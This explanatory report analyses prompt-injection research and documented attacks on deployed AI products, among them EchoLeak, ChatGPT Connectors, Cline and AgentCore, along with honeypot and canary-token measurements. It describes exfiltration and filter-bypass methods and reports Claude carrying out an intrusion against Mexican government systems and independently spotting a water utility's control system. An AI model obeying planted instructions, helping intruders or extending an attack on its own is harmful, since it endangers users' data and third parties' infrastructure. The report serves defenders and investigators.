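The contest gives little support to the idea that more capable models are generally easier to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores on a difficult science test, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. A model's family and training seemed to matter more. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding for Qwen, since a model's better ability to compare inputs can help an attacker with one kind of search, while better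 safety training blocks many other attacks.

Contestants had advantages that an outsider usually lacks. They saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right given how much the contestants knew, but a contest can't put an upper bound on skill, and someone with more time might find attacks the contestants missed.

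The results are especially relevant to incidents because the attacks had to be hidden. If the accounting firm's assistant sends a file and then gives its user a normal summary of the morning's email, the summary will not reveal the attack, but the record of tool calls might.

### Whether secrecy lowered the success rate

A few of these studies attacked the same target with different amounts of information about it, which is the most direct test of whether secrecy protects a model.

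| Target and attack | Extra information | Success with it | Success without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt injection | Word probabilities | 76.8% | 75.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompt injection | Word probabilities | 61.4% | 75.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini, altered images | Word probabilities | 87.7% | 50.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mid-sized Qwen, altered images | Word probabilities | 96.5% | 21.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
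| Vicuna 7B, exact harmful sentences | The target's own weights | 79.1% | 38.8% | Hayase and colleagues |
| Model with an optimised safety prompt, jailbreaks | Gradients | 96% | 98% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B with MELON, prompt injection | Design of the defence | 95% | 76% | Nasr and colleagues |

Hiding word probabilities made little difference to attacks that used text, but it usually gave considerable protection against altered images. A precise score shows more reliably than a text reply whether each tiny change to an image helped. With text, the search that used probabilities sometimes did worse than the one that used comparisons, including for injections on Llama-3.1-70B and jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 mini (56% against 98%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probability search in their jailbreak tests may have set off the model's defences by pushing it towards an agreeable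 opening such as "Sure".

Only two rows concern access to the weights, and their results differ. On Vicuna 7B, an open model, having the target's weights roughly doubled the success rate. The attacker without them could still see the target's word probabilities and used the weights of a larger Vicuna model to shortlist changes. In another experiment on Vicuna 7B, a version of the attack with random swaps needed fewer queries than the original gradient-based attack, but more than an improved version that used gradients.

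For the model with the safety prompt, the two attackers did equally well. But they used different methods and both succeeded close to 100% of the time, so the comparison could not have revealed a modest advantage from having the weights. The result also depends on current white-box methods. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. If better ways to use the weights are developed, keeping them secret will protect a model more than these figures suggest.

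Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret cut the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but three in four attacks still worked. Across these studies, secrecy had almost no effect on some attacks and made others slower or less successful. It completely stopped one kind, in which Zhang and colleagues altered an image to make Qwen and Llama models report a particular wrong object. That attack worked only when they had the models' word probabilities.

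### Figures for recent models

Some newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In Gray Swan's more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

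A model that resists attacks in one setting may be vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

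According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. For the two other versions of GPT-5.6, hidden attacks succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. The rates for hidden attacks are the relevant ones for the accounting firm, because an outsider can reach its assistant only by hiding instructions in an email.

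These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking companies because the tests differed too much. VentureBeat compared documents available in May 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported results after repeated attempts in some of them. OpenAI had given a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google had published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

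Even identical attacks may not test two models equally. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but contestants had built some of those attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

Jailbreak results also depend on the length of the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed frontier models for the technology company Cisco with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Newer releases also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well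 as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

### Why a low rate per attempt can mislead

The success rate of prompt injection per attempt depends on the attacks as much as on the model, and Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three published rates. In a Gray Swan contest, contestants succeeded in 0.5% of all their attempts, including rough first drafts. Attacks that had already worked on some model in the contest succeeded 2.5% of the time. In another Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack worked 4.7% of the time.

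An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attacker who tried 100 times against a system that blocks 99% of attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. From the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, probably partly because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that an attack succeeds 2% of the time against half of all systems and never against the other half. The average rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each system the attacker has compromised only 43% of them. If instead the attack always succeeded against 1% of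 systems and never against the rest, repeated attempts would not compromise any more systems than the first.

An attacker who sees the model's replies can raise the success rate by using each failure to improve the next attempt. The search by Zhang and colleagues took some jailbreaks from zero to 100% success this way. Testers therefore can't reliably calculate the long-run success rate from a single-attempt rate. They have to measure success after many attempts by attackers who can adapt.

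Monitoring can stop an attacker before he succeeds. If he has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the provider has a 5% chance of noticing and closing his account after each failure, his chance of succeeding before the ban is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many attempts he is willing to make. With ten accounts, his chance rises to about 84%. Zhang and colleagues, whose search produces long runs of similar queries, suggest that providers look for such runs.

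An account ban is less effective against indirect injection, because the hostile text reaches the model through the victim's account. The accounting firm could block a suspicious sender, but the attacker can write from another address. He can also develop the attack against his own model and send the firm only the finished version, so neither the firm nor its provider would see the failed attempts.

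A long run of failed attacks is only limited evidence that a system is secure. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate above 0.05% would be unlikely, because even at 0.05% the chance of 6,000 straight failures is only about 5%. But a 0.05% success rate would still give an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The calculation also applies only to attackers like those who took part. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and advises against deploying a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage.

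### From a vulnerable system to a compromised one

These experiments show that attackers can change what a model does without seeing its weights, sometimes guided only by its text replies. A successful test on the accounting firm's own assistant applies only to the version and settings tested. A laboratory result for the same underlying model is less direct evidence, because the firm may have added filters or withheld the tool that the attack needs.

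Neither result shows that anyone attacked the firm. If the assistant reads ten emails with hidden instructions in a year, and each has a 3% chance of working, the firm should expect 0.3 successful attacks a year. If the assistant also sends a file to the wrong address by mistake three times a year, a file that reaches a stranger is ten times as likely to be an error as an attack. With 1,000 hostile emails a year, the firm should expect 30 successful attacks, and an attack becomes ten times as likely as an error. Laboratory tests can measure the 3% chance, but the numbers of hostile emails and ordinary mistakes have to come from records of systems in use.

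## Documented attacks on deployed AI products

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can hack live AI products. In a few cases, real attackers have tampered with such products or used them against other targets. News reports tend to call both attacks, but a researcher's demonstration has no victims, because the researchers steal data they planted themselves. The demonstration proves that the product was vulnerable when they tested it, but not that a real attacker compromised it.

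### Demonstrations on live products

The demonstration closest to the accounting firm's situation is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company's email and documents and adding what it finds to the model's context, so an email from a stranger can end up beside confidential files. Aim Labs showed that one specially written email could make Copilot leak anything in its context without anyone clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses, including evading a classifier that Microsoft uses to catch prompt injections and getting around software that removes links from Copilot's answers.

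Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft confirmed the flaw in an advisory as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft also said that no attackers had reached users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

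Microsoft's confirmation is strong evidence that the flaw existed, because admitting a flaw harms a vendor. Its assurance that there were no victims is weaker evidence, because it suits the company and outsiders lack the logs to check it. The strength of that assurance also depends on how likely a search of the logs is to reveal an attack. If there was a 10% chance before the search that someone had exploited the flaw, and the search would reveal nine such attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the search would reveal only one in ten, the chance is still about 9%.

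Two researchers from the security firm Zenity, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, presented a similar attack on ChatGPT in August 2025. It used Connectors, a feature that links ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how they hid instructions in tiny white text in a document. When a user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the user's Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use) and put them in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the researchers. OpenAI already checked image addresses to prevent this, and the check blocked the first version of the attack, but the second version worked because the image was on a Microsoft storage service that the check accepted. Zenity calls this a "0-click" attack, but the user has to upload the document, whereas the EchoLeak attacker only had to send an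 email.

OpenAI mitigated the ChatGPT Connectors flaw, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The stolen keys came from a demonstration account, according to OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data via ChatGPT*, so the demonstration had no victims. The OECD entry still classifies the event as an AI incident because the exploit could have led to harm. A count of entries in such a database therefore includes demonstrations as well as actual thefts.

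In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that the attacks share one underlying problem: people now give models access to their email, calendars and memory along with the power to act. The attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, worked without fooling the model. The extension has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, and starts a task when the user clicks. The security firm Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether the click was real, so another extension could forge one.

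Constantin writes that any extension a user installs can do this, but according to The Hacker News (2026), the rogue extension must already be able to run a script on Anthropic's claude.ai site. In the default mode, the user must also approve the forged task, but switching on "Act without asking" removes that step.

Anthropic confirmed the reports, according to the trade site IT-Branschen, and said it was already tracking the forged-click flaw as part of wider security work. It classed a second finding, about a setting that skips permission requests, as informative, and Manifold agreed that an attacker could not exploit that one on its own. Anthropic closed both reports as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. In May, it had responded to an earlier flaw by limiting other extensions to a fixed set of tasks, which reduced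 what an attacker could do with a forged click. But the flaw was still not fixed when Manifold published. Manifold could forge the click in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) counts eight updates that left the faulty code unchanged. The demonstration is not evidence that any real extension has forged a click.

### A flaw that the vendor disputes

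In October 2026, Zenity published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service companies use to run their own agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent there and asked it in an ordinary chat to fetch its own temporary access credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so. By default, those credentials covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the researchers could read other agents' source code and private conversations.

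They could also write to the other agents' memories, and they planted entries that instructed an agent to fetch instructions from an attacker's web address before every answer. The stolen credentials expire within hours, but the planted memories would remain. A company that replaced its credentials after such an attack could believe it had recovered while its agents were still taking instructions from the attacker.

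Zenity's timeline shows how slowly the vendor's response emerged:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports to Amazon Web Services (AWS) that an agent can obtain its credentials. |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that the default permissions are too broad. |
| 14 February | AWS makes the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents. |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative". |
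| 22 June | Zenity finds the default permissions unchanged. |
| 29 September | Zenity finds that the default permissions no longer allow an agent to call other agents or read private conversations. |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes its findings. |

AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". That may be accurate, since a company can document a dangerous default. The underlying facts are fairly well established, though. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that AgentCore's starter toolkit gave agents overly broad permissions, and AWS eventually narrowed the default role. Zenity attacked an agent it had built, so its work is not evidence that anyone else used this method.

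### Attack text in a release of Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker tampered with the Amazon Q extension, which adds AWS's coding assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS understated the attack when it first published its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) on 23 July. It described an unapproved code change that someone had "attempted" and said that no end users were affected. In its 25 July update, AWS said the change had succeeded. The attacker had used an overly permissive access token to put malicious code into the extension's public source code, and version 1.84.0 had automatically included it.

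The malicious code reached users but failed because of a syntax error. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the editor loaded the extension, and it tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. The attacker's instructions to the assistant remained in the project's public history. PointGuard AI's *Clean to Factory State* (2025) reports that the instructions were to wipe the user's system, both locally and in the cloud.

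The preserved text is unusually good evidence of intent. An instruction to delete a stranger's files is clearly not a good-faith request, though its writer may have meant it as a warning or a stunt. AWS also admitted how the text got in and which version contained it. Together, the text and the admission prove a compromise of the release process, but not of the model. The call to the tool failed, so no model received the instructions and nobody learned whether Amazon Q would have obeyed them. PointGuard, which sells AI security products, says in its headline that the prompt "nearly wiped AWS accounts". That would have required working code, a compliant assistant, and a user with permission to delete the accounts' contents.

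Later demonstrations make it more plausible that the assistant would have complied. In an October 2025 advisory, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, AWS acknowledged a researcher's findings that malicious files could inject instructions into its coding tools. The user had to have a chat open and direct the assistant to the file, after which the assistant could run some commands without asking for confirmation. These findings concern how the assistant handles text it reads, whereas the July attacker exploited a badly configured token.

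### The tampered Cline package

Cline is a coding assistant that programmers have installed more than five million times. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent running on Claude to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, which hosts Cline's public code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went straight into the model's context. The agent could also run commands, so a stranger could write a title that made the agent run the stranger's code.

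*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes testing this on a copy of the setup, where Claude obeyed the planted instructions in every attempt. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that published Cline's nightly releases. Khan worked out that an attacker could tamper with those files to take over the release process and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

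Khan's test used Claude Opus 4.5, the model that best resisted attacks in Gray Swan's contest. The two results are compatible, because Khan needed only one instruction that worked in one setup. He also needed the agent only to install a package, a routine step in programming. The harmful code inside the package ran during installation, before the model could inspect it.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to publish a tampered version of the tool, 2.3.0. Cline admits these mistakes in its *Post-mortem* (2026).

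Version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers without their consent. The release was available for about eight hours, and Particle News' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The known harm to each user was small, because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and Cline found no theft of user data.

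The evidence of tampering is strong because investigators could compare the package with a known original. Cline found that the main program in version 2.3.0 was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous release, and that the attacker had only changed the version number and added the installation command. Outsiders could also detect the problem without Cline's cooperation. StepSecurity, a firm that protects software supply chains, saw from the registry's public data that someone had published the version by hand from a company account and that it lacked the signed record of origin carried by earlier releases, which an automated process had published.

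How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan found that several nightly releases had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract, his own publicly available tool for tampering with stored build files. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working Cline credentials. Khan considers the agent the most obvious entry point but writes that it is unclear whether the tampering started there. Cline confirms that the token was exposed and explains what an attacker could have done with the agent, but does not identify a hostile problem report that started the attack.

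Prompt injection is the likely first step in the Cline attack, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. Khan goes further in his conclusion, presenting the case as a real-world example of an AI agent's flaw enabling a conventional attack. A log showing that the agent read a hostile title and then ran the attacker's code would be much stronger evidence for that description than the failed releases are.

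The case also shows that a clean audit can be misleading. After Khan forwarded the anonymous warning, Cline replied that it had revoked every credential and found no unauthorised releases. Cline had checked both claims, but it had confirmed the npm deletion on a management page that did not list the exposed token. The audit of past releases could not show whether someone still held a working credential they had not yet used. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works before treating it as revoked.

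### Models used to break into Mexican government systems

An attacker can also use an AI model to hack other systems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder compromised several Mexican government organisations. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the operation. *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), an article in ProcessOnline by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that this material contained substantial evidence of how the intruder had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work.

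Dragos analysed the material on a municipal water and drainage utility. The intruder had compromised the utility's office network, using Claude as what Dragos calls the "primary technical executor". Claude then identified a connected system that mattered to the utility's physical operations, assessed it as a potentially valuable target and looked for a way into it from the office network. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to attack industrial equipment, and it describes an attempt to reach the control system, not a breach.

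Recovered records of this kind can show what an intruder asked for and what the model did in response. The damaged network alone could not show whether Claude or the human operator first noticed the control system. Dragos's finding that Claude noticed it "independently" depends on records of both the intruder's requests and the model's actions, and is only as reliable as those records are complete. An earlier request missing from the recovered material might have pointed Claude towards the utility's equipment. Investigators could check this by matching the recovered sessions to the account records that Anthropic and OpenAI hold.

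The victims of the intrusions were the government bodies, not users of Claude or GPT. Proof that a model helped an intruder does not prove that the intruder hacked the model. A model might help because a jailbreak defeated its safeguards, because it treated the work as authorised security testing, or because its safeguards did not cover the request. The sequence of requests and refusals would help an investigator distinguish these cases. Records of the model's work do not identify the intruder, whom Dragos still describes as unknown.

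### Instructions that Alibaba Cloud admitted sending

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. A developer had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some of his queries began to return errors. Some of the replies contained an attempted indirect prompt injection, a long block of English text addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company requested the user's login name and email address, the computer's public network address, and the agent's model, current task and instructions.

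The developer first had to establish where the text came from, since an intruder could have altered the tool or the connection. He repeated the request with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies a website, and found it was valid for Alibaba Cloud. The text appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying string, and small changes to the string returned ordinary errors. These checks suggested that the text came from the company's own service, but he ran them on one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

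In a statement from a verified account on the social network Weibo, Alibaba Cloud then confirmed where the prompt came from. It said that frequent calls by the user's agent had triggered an anti-abuse control, which blocked the requests and returned the prompt. It said the purpose was to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security.

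The company's admission is much better evidence of who sent the text than of why. Some of the requested details fit the company's explanation, since an agent's model and network address could help identify automated abuse. It is harder to see why an abuse check would need the agent's private instructions or the address of the project's code. The company also blamed a high rate of requests, yet the developer received the prompt after a single request with the right identifier. His earlier hour of heavy use might have flagged his account or connection, but the company has not explained the discrepancy.

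There is no evidence that the attempt succeeded. The developer supplied none of the information, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received data from anyone else's agent. Alibaba Cloud is clearly responsible for a deliberate attempt, whereas nobody has publicly identified the attacker in the Cline case, which certainly involved a compromise. Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop returning such requests as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use.

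### Flaws in the model and flaws around it

In most of the product flaws, the model followed instructions in text it should have ignored, and ordinary software gave the model too much power or failed to contain the result.

| Case | What the model did | What failed around it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Followed instructions in a stranger's email | A filter missed the attack, and link removal did not stop the leak. |
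| ChatGPT Connectors | Followed hidden text in a document | A safety check accepted the image address that carried the keys. |
| Claude for Chrome | Carried out a built-in task | The extension accepted a forged click. |
| AgentCore | Sent out its own credentials when a user asked | Default permissions covered every agent in the account and region. |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nothing, because the call to it failed | A token allowed the attacker to change code that went into a release. |
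| Cline | Followed planted instructions in Khan's tests | The agent could run commands and share files with the release process, and Cline left a stolen token active. |

A model's score on prompt-injection tests is little help in assessing the cases where the model was not at fault. A model that resisted every injection could still carry out a task started by a forged click, because the request looks legitimate in the model's context. An investigator who checked only that context might also mistake the request for a legitimate one, because the evidence of forgery would be in the browser.

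In the AgentCore and Cline cases, either a model that ignored hostile text or an agent with fewer permissions could have prevented much of the harm. If Cline's agent had ignored the planted text, an attacker would have needed another way in. Without the power to run commands, the agent could have produced little more than a bad reply to a problem report. Vendors have more control over permissions, since nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text. AWS narrowed permissions, Anthropic restricted the tasks that other extensions could start, and Cline removed the agent.

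None of these attacks required the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret would not have stopped them. The researchers who compromised Copilot and ChatGPT worked from outside, as any customer or correspondent could, and the Amazon Q attacker needed only a token for a code repository. Investigators mostly did not need the weights either, because the useful evidence was in package files, public code, server certificates and the attacker's own records.

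### Which cases become public

Published cases are a poor sample of all compromises, partly because the people who publish them have commercial interests. Zenity sells security for AgentCore, the same service whose weaknesses it exposed, and Dragos sells protection for industrial systems like the one at the Mexican utility. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which products a firm examines and how alarming its headlines are than to make it invent a demonstration, since anyone with access to the same version of the product can try to repeat it. Findings that rest on private records, such as Dragos's account of what Claude did, are harder for outsiders to check.

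Vendors have their own reasons not to disclose flaws. AWS closed Zenity's first AgentCore report as "informative", and Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days. The public learned of both problems because the researchers published them. A flaw that a company finds and fixes internally may never appear in any list.

Published cases leave out compromises that nobody noticed, and some attacks are easier to notice than others. The Amazon Q attacker left instructions in a public code history, the Cline attacker altered a package that anyone could compare with the previous one, and the Mexican intruder left records that researchers could recover. An injection that made the accounting firm's assistant copy a file and then give its user a normal summary would leave no comparable public trace. Such thefts could be rare, or common but unnoticed. Two known cases would imply about four compromises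 if investigators notice half of them, and about 200 if they notice one in a hundred. Nobody knows what share they notice, so the number of published cases can't be used to estimate how often AI products are compromised.

Investigators can still compare a published flaw's dates and mechanism with the incident. If the accounting firm had been using Copilot in March 2025, its assistant would have been vulnerable to EchoLeak. But that attack got data out through links in Copilot's answers, so it would not explain why an assistant sent a client file by email.

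## Measurements of attacks and leaks across deployed systems

Studies that cover many systems can detect attacks that never become public. Most count attempts but don't measure whether any succeeded. A 2026 study by Dragos is an exception. The company planted fake secrets in about two million prompts, and later use of those secrets pointed to break-ins at three companies that run AI models.

### Counts of attempts

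In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to plant text in the memory of AI assistants. The companies offered "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts in 60 days.

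These businesses wanted recommendations and weren't trying to steal anything, but this is still memory poisoning because the reader wanted only a summary. The figures show how many companies tried this but not how many assistants they influenced, because a prompt is counted even if nobody clicked the button or the assistant ignored it. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, so it has reasons both to publicise the threat and to play down how well the attack works on its own assistant.

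Searching web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems has the same limitation. A crawl records what is on a page but not what an agent did after reading it, and it can also pick up jokes and researchers' test pages.

Other researchers set up honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of honeypots that were built to look like real AI deployments and captured nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Zenity treats every interaction as coming from a real attacker. This definition is broad because it includes automated scanners, which probe large parts of the internet without knowing what they will find. A single scanner that contacted 50 decoys once a day for six weeks would produce 2,100 interactions.

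Zenity's observations about timing are more useful than its total. On 10 April 2026, a serious flaw became public in LiteLLM, a widely used program that routes requests to different model providers. Zenity's honeypots recorded the first attempts to exploit it within days, so a company that took a month to install the update would have been vulnerable while attackers were already looking for targets. But these attempts targeted ordinary software around the model, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone sends an assistant hidden instructions. Zenity also has a commercial interest in a high total, and attacks on decoys don't measure how often attacks on its customers would succeed.

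A honeypot can also measure theft if it contains something that looks worth stealing. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers with files that appear to contain cloud passwords. The passwords are canary tokens, unique fake secrets whose use triggers an alert. A scanner might download such a file automatically, but someone who then tries the password is acting on what they found. These servers were not AI services, so the thefts are not evidence that anyone compromised an AI service.

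### Why most alarms are not compromises

Companies that run AI systems often use a detector to flag suspicious prompts. Even if the detector is accurate, the number of prompts it flags can be a poor estimate of the number of attacks, because innocent prompts usually far outnumber attacks.

Suppose a company receives a million prompts and 1% of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts. The detector doesn't block anything, and 2% of attacks succeed whether or not it flags them. The table shows the results for these invented numbers, then for the same numbers with attacks making up only 0.01% of prompts.

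| | Attacks are 1% of prompts | Attacks are 0.01% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Innocent prompts flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Total alarms | 19,400 | 10,094 |
| Share of alarms that are real attempts | 49% | 0.9% |
| Flagged attacks that succeed | 190 | 1.9 |
| Share of alarms that mark a compromise | 1% | 0.02% |

In the first case, about half the alarms are real attempts, but only one alarm in 100 marks a compromise. The second case has one-hundredth as many attacks, but the same detector still raises more than half as many alarms, and only about one in 5,300 marks a compromise. A company that reported "10,000 attacks detected" in the second case would mostly be counting false alarms.

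Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks much more than catching more attacks would. If the detector caught all 100 attacks in the second case, they would still make up only 1% of alarms. If it still caught 95 but wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent prompts instead of 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the share of real attacks would rise to 49%.

Checking for a consequence of the attack also improves the odds. Suppose that the assistant contacts a new address after every successful attack, but after only one in 1,000 other flagged prompts. Among alarms followed by such a contact, 91% would mark a compromise in the first case and 16% in the second. The accounting firm should take a flagged email much more seriously if its assistant then wrote to a new address. But if attacks are rare enough, most such contacts after an alarm will still be coincidences.

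The detector also misses some compromises. In the first case, it fails to flag 500 attacks, ten of which succeed, so a company that investigated every alarm perfectly would still miss those ten.

### Why a unique secret is good evidence

A canary token avoids most of this problem because it produces very few false alarms. If each secret is a string of 20 random characters, with 32 possibilities for each, there are about 10³⁰ possible strings. Someone who made a billion guesses would have roughly a 2 in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing any of two million planted secrets, so anyone who uses one almost certainly got it from a copy.

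The secret also shows which copy leaked, if the researcher put it in only one place. If the accounting firm put the same fake password in an email and in a client folder, its use would show that one of them had leaked, but not which. If each had a different password, the firm could tell which one had leaked.

A suspicious reply from a model is much weaker evidence of a leak than a canary token. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether Google's Gemini service was leaking prompts between users. A model can invent text that looks exactly like another customer's prompt, so some fabrications will be indistinguishable from leaks. With a canary token, the evidence comes from outside the model and is a specific string that the researcher chose beforehand.

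### Two million planted secrets

Many businesses send prompts to an inference provider, which runs models on its own computers, rather than directly to the model's developer. They may reach the provider through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Each company along the way can read the prompt and the response. Some offer Zero Data Retention, a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses once the request is finished, but customers can't see whether a provider keeps that promise.

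Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. The secrets included AWS access keys tied to empty accounts, remote login passwords, web links and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. Dragos published the test on 19 November. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and Zero Data Retention settings were ignored.

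The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains that a planted secret can be learned in only one place, so any use of it means that someone read the prompt. Strictly, its use shows only that someone along the prompt's route read it, because a router or provider might pass the prompt to another company without telling the customer. Dragos found that one router had quietly forwarded some of its traffic, including one of Dragos's keys, to a marketplace of resellers, where a seller obtained the key.

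A leak from Dragos itself, which must have kept a list of the secrets, is possible but would poorly explain the largest breach. The thief had a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent all of them to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and every request from those windows had leaked. Someone who had stolen Dragos's list would have had keys sent to many providers on many dates, and no obvious reason to use only these.

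### Telling theft from logging and link-opening

Using a secret shows that someone read the prompt, but not whether they broke in to get it. Dragos sorted the leaks into three kinds by which secrets people used, what they did with them and how the prompts had travelled.

The first kind was theft from a provider. In the late October breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The thief must therefore have been copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, not taking the keys from the model or its stored answers. Dragos could work this out from outside the provider because its rejected requests also carried unique secrets.

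The thief's behaviour supports the finding of malicious intent. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thief tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add new users to the AWS accounts. This activity produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS. A security tool might test a leaked key so that it can warn the owner, but it wouldn't try to create a user.

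The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July. One attacker seems to have compromised two of the providers, because someone on a single rented server used secrets from both. In two of the breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for Zero Data Retention. That setting limits what a provider stores, so it doesn't protect against someone who copies requests as they arrive.

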